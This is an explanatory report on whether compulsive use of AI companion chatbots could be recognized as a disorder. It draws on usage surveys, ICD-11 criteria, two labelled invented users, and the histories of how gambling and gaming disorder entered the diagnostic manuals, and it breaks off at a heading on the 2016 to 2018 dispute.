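# How long it takes to recognize compulsive use of AI companions as a disorder

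## What is compulsive use of AI companions, and what would it mean to recognize it?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI build chatbots for this purpose, and many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. Some users find they cannot stop, even when they lose sleep, their grades fall or their relationships suffer. Researchers disagree about whether this is an addiction. "Compulsive use" is a more neutral term for use that a person repeatedly fails to control and continues despite harm.

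As of December 2026, no diagnostic manual lists compulsive use of AI companions as a disorder. Only two behavioral addictions (addictions to an activity rather than a substance) have their own diagnosis. Gambling is in both main manuals, and gaming is in one. The time those two took to be recognized is the best available guide to how long compulsive companion use might take, if the manuals ever include it.

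### Who uses AI companions

Over the past year, pollsters have put the share of people who use AI companions anywhere from 4% to 80%. They surveyed different groups and counted different things.

The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In its February 2026 survey of US adults, 4% said they had ever used a chatbot for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. The high figure comes from Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), which found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. That includes everyone who had ever tried one, and only about half of them were regular users.

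*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a figure between the two, classing 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users in May 2026. This group includes anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including simple amusement. Two thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. The 20% who turned to it when lonely amount to about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. But 38% of the group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, or about 10% of adult internet users. Probably between 5% and 10% of American adults, then, use a chatbot for company in the ordinary sense.

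The share is much higher among young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In a study by the Christian youth organization Young Life, more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they opened up to it more readily than to some friends or family members.

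Almost half of US children aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), though that figure counts chatbots of every kind. The same survey suggests that wide use need not mean strong attachment. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teens and 66% of tweens chose YouTube.

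In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, so a disorder tied to purpose-built companion apps would miss a large part of the behavior. Attachment also matters for a diagnosis, and it varies widely among users. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of the Elon group would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot, the chatbot had made them lonelier, or something else had caused both.

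All of this measures how many people use AI, how often they use it, or how they feel. Pew's fuller report on the same survey, *Americans and AI* (2026), reports that 4% of adults use chatbots "almost constantly", but even that figure doesn't show whether those people could stop if they wanted to.

### What makes use compulsive

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases, whose eleventh revision (ICD-11) has a general category for disorders that arise from "repetitive rewarding behaviours other than the use of dependence-producing substances", as quoted in Find-A-Code's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours*. Its two named disorders, gambling disorder and gaming disorder, share three core features. WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020) lists these features for gaming, and they apply to AI companion use with little change.

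The first feature is impaired control, meaning the person cannot reliably decide when to start, how long to go on or when to stop. The second is increasing priority, in which the activity takes precedence over other interests and daily life. The third is continuation or escalation despite bad consequences. A diagnosis requires all three, and the pattern must also cause functional impairment, which is significant damage to the person's family life, work, study, health or another important area of life. The pattern is normally evident for at least 12 months, but a clinician may accept a shorter period if the patient meets every other requirement and the symptoms are severe, according to the ICD-11 text in Coding Ahead's *Disorders Due To Addictive Behaviours*.

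WHO's 2020 account of this definition requires significant impairment, while the wording quoted in World Economic Forum's *'Gaming disorder' has been classified as a mental health condition* (2018) allows "marked distress" as an alternative. The difference would matter for someone who still gets to work every day but is miserable about the hours spent with a chatbot.

The priority feature is also harder to judge for companions than for games. When a teenager gives up football for a game, the change is easy to see. But a housebound person who talks to a chatbot all day may have had few activities to give up, so a clinician would have to ask how that person spent their days before.

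Most studies of chatbot "addiction" do not start from the ICD-11. They borrow an older six-component model, which the British psychologist Mark Griffiths made popular as a common description of all addictions, whether to a drug or to an activity. Applied to companions, the components are:

- Salience: the chatbot dominates the person's thoughts, even when it is switched off.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to lift or calm their feelings.
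- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels irritable, anxious or low without it.
- Conflict: the use causes quarrels with other people, clashes with other activities or inner struggle.
- Relapse: the person cuts down and then slides back.

Conflict resembles the ICD-11's harm, relapse resembles impaired control, and salience resembles the increasing priority given to gaming. The other three components don't match any of the ICD-11's core features, and GCP.Network, a website for clinicians, doesn't list them as features of gaming disorder either. A gamer could show all three and still not have the disorder if there were no loss of control or harm.

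Mood modification is an especially poor sign of problematic use with emotional-support chatbots, because they are meant to provide comfort. In the Elon survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. A questionnaire built from the six components could have counted that answer toward an addiction score for each of them.

### Two invented users

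Ruth is 41, lives alone and talks to a Replika character for about three hours most evenings. Two years ago it was half an hour. She thinks about the character at work, uses it to unwind, and was short-tempered for days after an update changed its manner. She also does her job well, sees her sister on Sundays, and left her phone in a drawer during a week-long hiking trip without much trouble.

Owen is a 20-year-old student who has instructed a general-purpose AI assistant to act as his girlfriend. He talks to it for about two hours a night. He has deleted his account four times and opened a new one within a week each time. He has left his football team and failed two courses because he sleeps through morning classes, and he knows that the nightly conversations are the reason. This has gone on for 14 months.

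Ruth has no disorder under the ICD-11 features. She can stop, she puts the habit aside when her sister visits, and nothing in her life has suffered. Her three hours would not make it a disorder by themselves, just as no particular amount of gaming makes a gaming disorder. Owen spends fewer hours than Ruth, but he shows all three features, his functioning is clearly impaired, and the pattern has lasted more than a year. If the ICD-11 had a companion version of gaming disorder, he would probably qualify. His clinician would first need to consider whether something else explained the pattern. The gaming entry excludes bipolar disorder, for example, and a depressed student may also miss classes and withdraw from friends.

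The six-component model separates Ruth and Owen less clearly. Ruth shows four of the six components: salience, mood modification, tolerance and withdrawal. A questionnaire that adds up points could therefore give her a score close to Owen's. Estimates of how common compulsive use is will depend on which of the two approaches the researchers used.

Use can also fall between ordinary and disordered, as it might if Ruth began to stay up until three every night. For gaming, the ICD-11 has a separate entry, hazardous gaming, for play that raises the risk of harm without yet amounting to a disorder. It has no such entry for companion use.

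### What the manuals are for, and what a listing changes

Owen's clinician can look in two books. One is the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which covers only mental disorders. American clinicians diagnose from it, and researchers in many other countries use its criteria. A condition can have a full listing in the DSM, as an official diagnosis with its own name and criteria, or a provisional listing in Section III, which is for conditions that need further study. A provisional listing is not an official diagnosis.

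The ICD covers all illnesses, and by treaty WHO's 194 member states use it as the standard when they report health information to WHO, according to *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (WHO, 2024). In the ICD-11, gambling disorder has the code 6C50, gaming disorder has 6C51, and "other specified" disorders due to addictive behaviors have a residual code, 6C5Y. A clinician in a country that uses the ICD-11 could give Owen that residual code today. An American clinician working from the DSM would find no entry for his problem and would most likely record whatever depression or anxiety came with it.

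A listing of its own would change three things for people like Owen, to different degrees.

First, recognition can affect who pays for treatment. Many governments use the ICD to help define which health services they must provide free or at a subsidy, and American insurers expect a diagnostic code on a claim. A named diagnosis therefore makes it easier for clinics to bill for treatment and for health ministries to budget for it, but it does not oblige anyone to pay. When the games industry objected to gaming disorder, WHO answered that the entry was "only a clinical description" and did not deal with prevention or treatment, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *WHO*. Treatment can also begin before a disorder is listed. For example, WHO says clinics in many parts of the world were already running programs for people with the same symptoms before gaming disorder entered the ICD-11.

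Research probably gains more, because agreed criteria let teams in different countries study the same condition and compare their results, instead of each inventing a scale. Even a provisional listing can help. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops* credits the DSM's provisional criteria for internet gaming disorder with prompting a run of studies. This creates a circular problem. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, WHO admits a category only if it is useful and there is sufficient evidence that the condition exists, but much of the evidence tends to arrive after someone has written the criteria.

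The third change is in health statistics. A condition with its own code appears separately in national figures, but 6C5Y combines different conditions, so Owen could be counted in the same row as someone who cannot stop using social media. Ministers could not tell from that row whether companion cases were rising. WHO says that countries take a disorder's inclusion in the ICD into account when they plan public health strategies and monitor trends.

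### The recognition lag

The recognition lag is the time from a starting event to an end event. Both need stating because the choice of events can change the answer by years or even decades.

How long it took to recognize gaming disorder depends on which event counts as recognition. The DSM listed it provisionally, in Section III, in 2013. WHO released the ICD-11, with gaming disorder as a full listing, in mid-2018, and the world's health ministers approved it on May 25, 2019. The ICD-11 took effect on January 1, 2022, when reporting to WHO under it began. From the same starting point, the time to recognition is more than eight years longer if it ends on that date than if it ends at the provisional listing. A full DSM listing provides no end date, because the manual's 2022 text revision left gaming in Section III.

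Health systems don't necessarily start using a new revision of the ICD when it enters into force. They were still collecting data under the previous revision when *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter on mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* appeared, and American insurance claims still use a national version of that older revision. For a patient, the date that matters may be when the local clinic changes its software.

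The starting date is no easier to fix. One option is the date when mass use began, but the disagreement among pollsters affects that too. In the Elon survey, 17% of companion users, or roughly 5% of adult internet users, said the relationship had lasted three years or more. If one adult in twenty counts as mass use, it began in the United States by about 2023, or perhaps a little earlier, since the survey could not count people who had already stopped. If the threshold is one in four, the date is closer to 2026. Another option is to count from the first popular product, which could move the start back to 2017, when Replika opened to the public.

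The other candidate is the first clinical description, when a clinician publishes an account of patients with the problem. Anyone can look up its date, but it comes late, since doctors see patients before they write about them. In Psychiatric Times' *Gaming addiction ICD 11 issues and implications*, a clinician recalls young patients who would not stop playing and flew into a rage when their parents took the game away, a nearly recognizable pattern that was then still "difficult to name".

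The two starting points may be only a few years apart for a new technology, because researchers now study a popular product almost as soon as it appears. For gambling they are thousands of years apart, since people gambled long before there were psychiatrists. The only sensible starting point for gambling is therefore the first clinical description.

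## How did gambling become a diagnosis, and how long did it take?

People wrote about ruinous gambling long before doctors did. *Clinical and Research Implications of Gambling Disorder in DSM-5* (Weinstock and Rash, 2014) cites the Mahabharata, an ancient Hindu epic in which a prince loses his kingdom, his freedom and his wife at dice. Doctors took up the subject in the nineteenth century. The American Psychiatric Association made compulsive gambling a diagnosis in 1980 and moved it to the addictions chapter of its manual in 2013.

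### Medical interest before there was a diagnosis

The French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol proposed the first medical theory that covered gambling. In 1810 he described the monomanias, in which a person of otherwise sound mind has a single pathological preoccupation. He thought some of these people had an irresistible impulse to steal, set fires, drink or gamble. The idea was popular for 60 or 70 years, and French lawyers used it to plead insanity. *The categorization of pathological gambling and the Impulse-Control Disorders Not Elsewhere Classified* (Rosenthal, 2005) argues that the DSM's later chapter on impulse control descends from Esquirol's idea.

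American doctors were writing about gamblers by the 1830s, according to the National Research Council's *Pathological Gambling* (1999), a review Congress requested. In 1834 the physician Charles Caldwell called gambling an addictive vice that would drive men mad. Four years later a physician named Taylor described gamblers' secrecy and shame, their neglect of work and family, their thefts to pay for bets, and their suicides. His description covers most of the criteria the DSM would list a century and a half later. But the temperance movement was campaigning against gambling at the time, and Caldwell's address was on "the vice of gambling", so it is hard to tell how much of this was medical judgment and how much was moral.

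Psychoanalysts began publishing case reports on gamblers in 1914, and often called these patients addicts. In 1928 Freud grouped gambling with alcoholism and drug dependence. He thought gamblers played for the sake of gambling, not for the money. The idea that gambling could be an addiction was in print 85 years before the DSM's editors adopted it.

Legal gambling spread in the 1930s, when Nevada reopened its casinos and 21 states opened racetracks with betting. Gamblers Anonymous, a self-help fellowship that borrowed its spiritual principles from people recovering from other addictions, held its first meeting in Los Angeles in December 1957. Its list of 20 questions became the usual way to decide whether someone was a "compulsive gambler". Gamblers used it for about 20 years before psychiatrists agreed on a test, and the later psychiatric classifications grew out of it.

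In the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Custer set up the first specialized inpatient programs for gamblers (Lavelle, 2026, *Gambling studies pioneer Robert Custer bet on compassion*). By then, a University of Michigan survey for a federal commission had classed 0.77% of American adults as probable compulsive gamblers, according to the National Gambling Impact Study Commission's *Problem and Pathological Gambling* (1999).

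### The 1980 listing

DSM-III, published in 1980, listed "pathological gambling" as a full disorder, with no provisional stage first. Its editors put it in a chapter on impulse control, alongside kleptomania and pyromania.

Most accounts credit Custer with getting pathological gambling into DSM-III. The National Research Council, for example, wrote in 1999 that the listing came about largely through his efforts. In *Inclusion of pathological gambling in DSM-III*, Rosenthal (2020) checked this account against the records of Gamblers Anonymous, the American Psychiatric Association and a national council on problem gambling. He also talked to people who had taken part, including Robert Spitzer, who chaired the DSM-III task force. He concluded that Custer had no part in the decision to include the disorder.

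Custer shaped what the entry said. While the rest of the committee was preoccupied with conceptual problems, he concentrated on how a gambling problem progresses and what harm it does. The resulting description fitted the definition of an addiction, even though the entry was in the impulse-control chapter.

Rosenthal's version is probably the better one, because it rests on archives as well as on the memories of people looking back several decades, while the older story has little support beyond repetition. On his evidence, gambling is not a good example of a determined clinician speeding up the recognition of a disorder, as it would be if Custer had secured the listing.

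Spitzer's task force worked on DSM-III from 1974 to 1980 and added more than 100 disorders. In an interview about the anxiety disorders that Lane (2022) published, Spitzer said that new categories came down to whether the members of a working group "recognize clinically a subgroup that they thought ought to have a different name". Once the group had split off panic disorder from the older "anxiety neurosis", it named what was left generalized anxiety disorder. He also admitted that two of the new diagnoses, avoidant personality disorder and social phobia, were basically the same thing. Members settled many questions by vote. *How Voting and Consensus Created the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (2016), a study of the association's archives and interviews with task force members, found that votes were central even in setting diagnostic criteria.

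Gambling seems to have entered the DSM in the same way. Nobody tested the criteria beforehand, and the National Research Council says they were based on the experience of Custer and other clinicians. Petry (2006), in *Should the scope of addictive behaviors be broadened to include pathological gambling?*, found no known studies that had evaluated them. The full text of the entry, reprinted in the National Academies' *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders Criteria for Pathological Gambling*, says only "No information" under prevalence, although the Michigan survey was four years old by then.

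A person qualified for the diagnosis if they were chronically and progressively unable to resist impulses to gamble and met at least three of seven other criteria. Five of the seven were about money, such as defaulting on debts or borrowing from loan sharks. The patients clinicians knew at the time were almost all men who bet illegally, and Petry thinks the entry described them. It called pathological gamblers overconfident, "somewhat abrasive" and "big spenders". A woman who quietly spent her wages on slot machines would have been hard to recognize from that description.

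No committee could admit a disorder so lightly now, because the American Psychiatric Association asks for evidence first.

### The revisions of 1987 and 1994

Critics complained that the 1980 criteria had a middle-class bias and focused too much on outward consequences. The editors of the 1987 revision therefore adapted the criteria for substance dependence, replacing "use of a substance" with "gambling." Only one of the nine new criteria, "chasing" lost money by returning another day to win it back, was specific to gambling. A diagnosis now required four of the nine.

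Clinicians disliked this version too, and within a year some wanted a compromise between the two versions. Researchers gave a questionnaire to 222 people who described themselves as compulsive gamblers and to 104 people with substance problems who gambled at least socially, and kept the items that best distinguished the groups. Preoccupation with gambling, for example, applied to 97% of the first group and 3% of the second. A field trial with 453 people followed. The 1994 edition, DSM-IV, required five of ten criteria for a diagnosis. These were the first gambling criteria to undergo any such testing.

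The committee for the 1994 edition unanimously agreed to define the disorder by loss of control, progression, preoccupation, and continued gambling despite the consequences. Rosenthal, who helped draft the 1994 criteria, said this was clearly the definition of an addiction. The senior editors replaced it with a blander sentence about "maladaptive gambling behavior" to match the other entries. Gambling stayed in the impulse-control chapter, and Rosenthal suspected that turf and politics were at least part of the reason. The classification also had little to do with the criteria. From 1987 on, clinicians diagnosed gamblers with criteria adapted from those for drug dependence, but the disorder was listed in the same chapter as pyromania.

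### The move to the addictions chapter

The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013 with four main changes to the gambling entry. The evidence was much stronger for some changes than for others.

In DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association renamed pathological gambling "gambling disorder", partly to match the other names in the chapter it had been moved to and partly to reduce stigma. The new name needed no research.

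The best-supported change was dropping the criterion about illegal acts, such as fraud or theft to pay for gambling. In a large community sample that Weinstock and Rash describe, more than 60% of people who met eight to ten criteria had committed such acts, compared with 0.4% of those who met one or two. The criterion identified severe cases but did little to distinguish gamblers with the disorder from those without it. When it was removed and the threshold left unchanged, fewer than 3% of patients lost their diagnosis.

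The DSM-5 lowered the threshold for diagnosis from five criteria to four, out of the nine that remained. Several studies had found that four gave the most accurate diagnoses, but they judged accuracy by whether people had sought treatment, and many people with serious problems never do. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* later compared the two editions, using pooled data on 3,247 people from Canada, the United States and Spain. It found modest gains in accuracy, chiefly because the new rules missed fewer cases. However, it compared patients from gambling clinics with people from the community, who are easier to tell apart than the borderline cases for which a threshold matters most.

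Finally, the editors moved gambling from the impulse-control chapter to the chapter on alcohol and drug disorders, which they renamed "Substance-Related and Addictive Disorders". Gambling became the first behavioral addiction in any diagnostic manual.

Charles O'Brien, who chaired the responsible work group, gave the main argument in Psychiatric News' *Gambling Disorder to Be Included in Addictions Chapter* (2013). In his view, addiction is a disorder of the brain's reward system, whether gambling or alcohol repeatedly activates that system. When researchers show gamblers or drug addicts pictures connected with their addiction, the same brain areas become active.

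The genetic evidence supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. Petry cites a study of 6,718 men from a registry of Vietnam-era twins, in which family factors (genes or a shared childhood) explained 62% of the variation in who developed a gambling problem. In a further analysis, only 12% to 20% of the genetic variation in gambling risk overlapped with the risk of alcohol dependence.

The third piece of evidence was that clinicians treat gambling with twelve-step programs, cognitive-behavioral therapy, motivational interviewing and drugs that block opioid receptors, all of which they also use for alcohol or drug problems. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because therapists also use cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression and anxiety. The opioid blockers are more specific to addiction, but American regulators had not approved any medication for gambling.

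Supporters also pointed out that gamblers often have alcohol or drug problems. Petry, writing seven years before the change, did not think this overlap could show which chapter gambling belonged in, because gamblers had raised rates of other disorders too. In one large survey, over 70% of pathological gamblers had an alcohol disorder, but they also had raised rates of mood, anxiety and personality disorders.

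Part of the case for the move was also circular. Weinstock and Rash list among their reasons the five symptoms that appear in both sets of criteria. But the sets share symptoms partly because the 1987 editors had copied them from one to the other. Petry had warned that similar criteria could make the two conditions look artificially alike in their symptoms and in how often they occur together.

Moving gambling disorder to the addictions chapter was reasonable on balance. The brain, genetic and treatment findings all lean toward it, and no other chapter fit better. But the findings did not settle the question, and the committee decided by vote, subject to an oversight committee that could overrule it. The move also left the thresholds inconsistent, since a substance use disorder requires two of 11 criteria and gambling disorder requires four of nine. Someone with three symptoms (loss of control,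 preoccupation and harm to their life) therefore has a mild disorder if the cause is alcohol but no disorder if it is gambling.

WHO made the same change in the ICD-11. *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* notes that the previous revision had listed gambling under "habit and impulse" disorders.

### How long it took

The recognition lag for gambling can be anything from six years to two centuries, depending on where the count starts.

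| Starting event | Years to the full listing (1980) | Years to the addictions chapter (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Esquirol describes the monomanias (1810) | 170 | 203 |
| Taylor's account of gamblers (1838) | 142 | 175 |
| First psychoanalytic case reports (1914) | 66 | 99 |
| Nevada reopens its casinos (1931) | 49 | 82 |
| Gamblers Anonymous first meets (1957) | 23 | 56 |
| First modern state lottery, in New Hampshire (1964) | 16 | 49 |
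| Work on DSM-III begins (1974) | 6 | 39 |

The most defensible date for a first clinical description is 1914, because the psychoanalysts were publishing cases of their own patients. Esquirol mentioned gambling as one impulse among several, and Taylor's account belongs as much to the temperance movement as to medicine. Counted from 1914, the listing took 66 years.

The length of the 66-year wait mostly reflects when psychiatrists began to revise their manual in earnest, and is a poor guide to how long they needed to study gamblers. For more than half of that time the DSM did not exist, since the first edition appeared only in 1952. The second edition, in 1968, offered little opportunity to add gambling, because the Americans had decided to adopt WHO's classification almost unchanged. Spitzer told Lane that the differences between the two were trivial. DSM-III was the first edition whose editors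 were free to add disorders on a large scale, and they added gambling within six years of starting work.

The next delay lasted 33 years, from 1980 to 2013. Gamblers already had a diagnosis, and the dispute was over which chapter of the manual it belonged in. Some of the delay was due to a lack of evidence, since most of the brain and genetic research dates from the 1990s or later. Much of the rest was due to the publishing schedule. The editors left gambling where it was in 1994, and the next full edition came out 19 years later.

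The later delay mattered less to patients, because gamblers could receive the diagnosis throughout and researchers could study it. The delay still did some harm. Clinics for alcohol and drug problems seldom looked for gambling problems in their patients, and supporters of the 2013 move hoped that a shared chapter would change that. For someone who cannot stop using an AI companion, a first listing in any chapter would matter far more than whether the manual calls the problem an addiction.

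### Research came mostly after the listing

In a history of the category, Collins writes that the pathological gambler rarely appeared in psychiatric writing before 1980 and that research expanded rapidly afterwards. Publication counts partly support this. Shaffer, Stanton and Nelson (2006), in *Trends in Gambling Studies Research*, found 2,246 journal articles on gambling from 1903 to 2003. Only 70 appeared before 1964, about one a year, and almost a third appeared in the last five years.

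These totals don't show that the listing caused the growth. A single exponential curve, with no change in growth rate at 1980, fits the whole century fairly well. Legal gambling was also spreading fast. By 1999, 37 states had lotteries and 21 had casinos or similar venues, so researchers would have had more gamblers to study even without the DSM listing. The count also includes laboratory work on risk and decision-making, much of it unrelated to any disorder.

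The databases tagged 28% of all the articles with "pathological gambling", and 35% of those from 1999 to 2003. By a rough calculation, about 40% of the century's articles with that tag came out in those last five years, roughly two decades after the DSM listed the disorder. Some of the rise must be due to the label itself, which indexers had less reason to use before the listing.

The listing's clearest effect was on what researchers could measure. In the 1980s they built a 20-question survey, the South Oaks Gambling Screen, around the new diagnosis, and it became the standard tool for counting pathological gamblers. The DSM had no information on prevalence in 1980, but its 1987 edition estimated that 2% to 3% of adults were pathological gamblers. The screen also carried over the weaknesses of the untested criteria. Nine of its 20 questions were about where the gambler borrowed money, and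 in one national survey it classified 4% of people as pathological gamblers, compared with 2% for questions based on the 1994 criteria.

Good research on problem gambling was still scarce 19 years after the listing. In 1999, the National Research Council reviewed more than 4,000 references. About 1,600 concerned problem gambling, and only about 300 of those were empirical studies. The committee judged much of the available research to be "of limited scientific value" and relied heavily on a small body of newer work. It could not say whether any treatment was better than another, or how many people recovered on their own.

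The 1980 text described the disorder as tending to be chronic, which is how it would look to clinicians who mainly saw patients in treatment. Later surveys of the general population found that about a third of people who had ever had the disorder had not met the criteria in the past year, and that few of them had sought professional help. The 2013 text accordingly allows for a disorder that comes and goes.

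Some psychiatrists have listed a disorder in order to get this research started. Rosenthal recalled that the committee for the 1994 edition doubted whether intermittent explosive disorder (sudden outbursts of aggression), which was listed alongside gambling, really existed, and kept it in the manual so that someone would find out. Nobody seems to have planned this for gambling, but listing it had much the same effect. Much of the evidence behind the 2013 reclassification comes from studies that used the diagnosis to choose their subjects, so researchers could hardly have gathered it before the diagnosis existed.

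## How did gaming become a diagnosis in one manual but not the other?

The American Psychiatric Association gave gaming a provisional listing in the DSM in 2013 and has not changed it since. WHO gave it a full listing in the ICD-11 five years later. Both organizations relied on largely the same research, with the same weaknesses. But the DSM has a section for conditions that need further study and the ICD-11 does not, so WHO had to either list gaming disorder or leave it out.

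### From Space Invaders to "internet addiction"

The Japanese company Taito released the arcade game Space Invaders in June 1978 and shipped about 500,000 machines in a year and a half. Café owners turned their shops into game centers, teenagers waited in long lines to play, and police and school groups investigated, according to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*.

The first clinical reports appeared in the early 1980s. Donald Ross, Douglas Finestone and Gordon Lavin, of Duke University's medical center, described three men who were obsessed with Space Invaders. Tedium (2021) quotes their explanation that each man was handling anger about a recent commitment to marriage. In 1982 Nilles described something similar and called it "computer catatonia".

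A year later two school counselors, Soper and Miller, gave an account much closer to modern ones. They thought video game addiction was like any other behavioral addiction, according to Griffiths and Pontes in *A history and overview of videogame addiction* (2020). They described players who played compulsively, lost interest in other activities, mixed mainly with other addicts and got the shakes when they tried to stop.

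The early evidence for video game addiction was not strong. The reports of the 1980s were case studies and anecdotes, mostly about teenage boys in arcades. The first proper study, by Shotton in 1989, covered 127 people who had been "hooked" on home video games for at least five years, but it relied only on their own reports that they were addicted. Shotton found them generally intelligent, motivated and successful. A 1991 clinical report, mentioned by the Royal College of Psychiatrists, described boys who wet themselves because they would not leave a Super Mario game, and who recovered once they learned to pause it.

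In the 1990s British researchers surveyed schoolchildren using the DSM's gambling criteria, adapted for games. The gambling criteria had themselves been adapted from those for drug dependence. In 2002 the psychologist John Charlton argued that such surveys probably measured preoccupation with games rather than addiction. His research suggested that preoccupation, euphoria and tolerance also occur in people who are simply very keen players.

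"Internet addiction" began as a joke in the mid-1990s, when the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg invented an "Internet Addiction Disorder" to make fun of how complicated and rigid the DSM was. He was alarmed when people recognized themselves in it, and he renamed it "pathological Internet-use disorder" to avoid suggesting that the internet was an addictive substance. If addiction covered everything people can overdo, he said, "then you must talk about people being addicted to books".

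Researchers soon began using the term "internet addiction" seriously. Griffiths wrote the first paper on it, according to *Psychometric properties of the Problematic Online Gaming Questionnaire (POGQ)*, and he and the American psychologist Kimberly Young used the term for people who neglected the rest of their lives to be online. They disagreed about what such people were addicted to. Young saw online gaming addiction as a form of internet addiction because she thought the internet itself made it easier for gaming to become a problem. Griffiths separated addiction to the internet from addictions that people pursue on it, such as gambling or gaming. Both manuals eventually singled out gaming, but the DSM kept "Internet" in the name and the ICD-11 covers online and offline play.

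### Treatment and state programs before any diagnosis

Online role-playing games such as World of Warcraft attracted players of all ages during the 2000s, and researchers published about sixty studies of gaming addiction between 2000 and 2010. Some of the studies used brain scans or genetic tests as well as questionnaires.

Governments in East Asia acted before the results were in. By 2008 South Korea had reportedly set up more than 140 counseling centers for online addiction, and it later blocked online play for children between midnight and 6 a.m. Consumers International's *Game changer* describes a "fatigue system" that China introduced, under which players earned no experience points after five hours. In Japan, a clinic for internet addiction opened in 2011 and could not keep up with demand.

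In *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (2018), van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues cite research showing that South Korea's night-time gaming ban had a negligible benefit and some bad effects. In some countries, families sent children to military-style "gaming-addiction camps" without any evidence that the camps worked, and reports of physical and psychological abuse followed.

There were patients in the West too, though it is hard to say how many. In a 2004 survey by Woog, two thirds of the American mental health professionals who replied had treated someone for excessive computer use in the past year. But only 229 of the 5,000 people sampled replied, and those who had seen such patients were probably the most likely to reply.

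### The provisional listing of 2013

The work group that moved gambling to the addictions chapter of DSM-5 also debated whether to include internet addiction as a whole. It reviewed more than 250 articles, according to *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder*. It settled on gaming alone and put "Internet Gaming Disorder" in Section III.

A key reason for stopping there was that researchers had no standard criteria. A 2013 review by King and colleagues found that 63 studies, with a total of 58,415 participants, had used 18 different questionnaires. These differed on the core signs of addiction and on what score indicated a disorder, and most did not measure how long the problem had lasted. Gambling, by contrast, had been an official diagnosis since 1980.

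Nancy Petry and Charles O'Brien, writing for the group in 2013, set four conditions for a full listing:

- Researchers must identify the features that define the disorder.
- The criteria must prove reliable and valid in different cultures.
- Surveys of representative samples around the world must establish how common it is.
- Researchers must study its causes and biology.

The provisional entry requires at least five of nine criteria and clinically significant impairment or distress. The criteria are preoccupation with games, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, failed attempts to cut down, loss of interest in other activities, continued play despite problems, lying about the amount of play, playing to escape a bad mood, and risking or losing a relationship, job or education. This gives 256 combinations of symptoms that qualify, and two patients with five symptoms each may have only one in common.

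A person can also meet five criteria without any loss of control. If the entry covered chatbots, Ruth, the Replika user with the steady job, would meet four: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance and escape. If she lied to her sister once about her evenings, she would meet a fifth. Only the separate requirement of impairment or distress would keep her from a diagnosis.

### Why WHO went further

WHO's experts disagreed at first. Some members of its working group on impulse-control disorders thought the evidence was insufficient, a view the Royal College of Psychiatrists traces to a 2014 paper by Grant. WHO's addictions experts took up the subject instead. They began with problem behaviors involving electronic devices and the internet in general, acknowledged that these needed more research, and then focused on gaming as the greatest concern.

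From 2014 WHO held yearly expert meetings, including in Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul. In all, 66 experts from 25 countries took part under strict conflict-of-interest rules, according to *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025). By 2015 gaming disorder was in the draft ICD-11, two years after the American Psychiatric Association had decided it was not ready to be a diagnosis.

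Two years is not long enough for the evidence to have changed much. One explanation is that the two groups had different options. Section III let the American group draft criteria, invite research and put off the decision, but WHO had no equivalent section. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that WHO should leave gaming out because it could not propose a tentative diagnosis. The addictions experts seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, because leaving gaming out would have given clinics nothing to work with until the next revision.

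The two bodies also weighed different evidence. The American group wanted agreed criteria, surveys and biological evidence. According to *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, WHO relied on published studies too, along with case series and its experts' clinical experience. It also gave weight to demand for treatment, which was most visible in East Asia, where three of the four named meetings took place.

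The positions of two experts suggest that the structure of the manuals mattered more than any disagreement over facts. Petry, who had helped explain the DSM's caution in 2013, signed a defense of WHO's full listing in 2018. That same year, Jon Grant co-wrote *Balancing validity, utility and public health considerations* (2018), a letter by Stein, Billieux and colleagues that supporters of the listing cite. New research may have persuaded them both, but they could also have consistently believed that gaming belonged in Section III of one manual and in the main text of another that had no Section III.

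WHO also wrote a stricter definition. The ICD-11 requires all three of its core features and leaves out tolerance, withdrawal, lying and escape. John Saunders and colleagues, who included members of WHO's working group on substance use, explained that it was still unclear whether tolerance and withdrawal were consistent features of the problem. Yen and colleagues later compared the two definitions and found that the ICD-11 had the higher threshold, mainly because it puts more weight on impairment.

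### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

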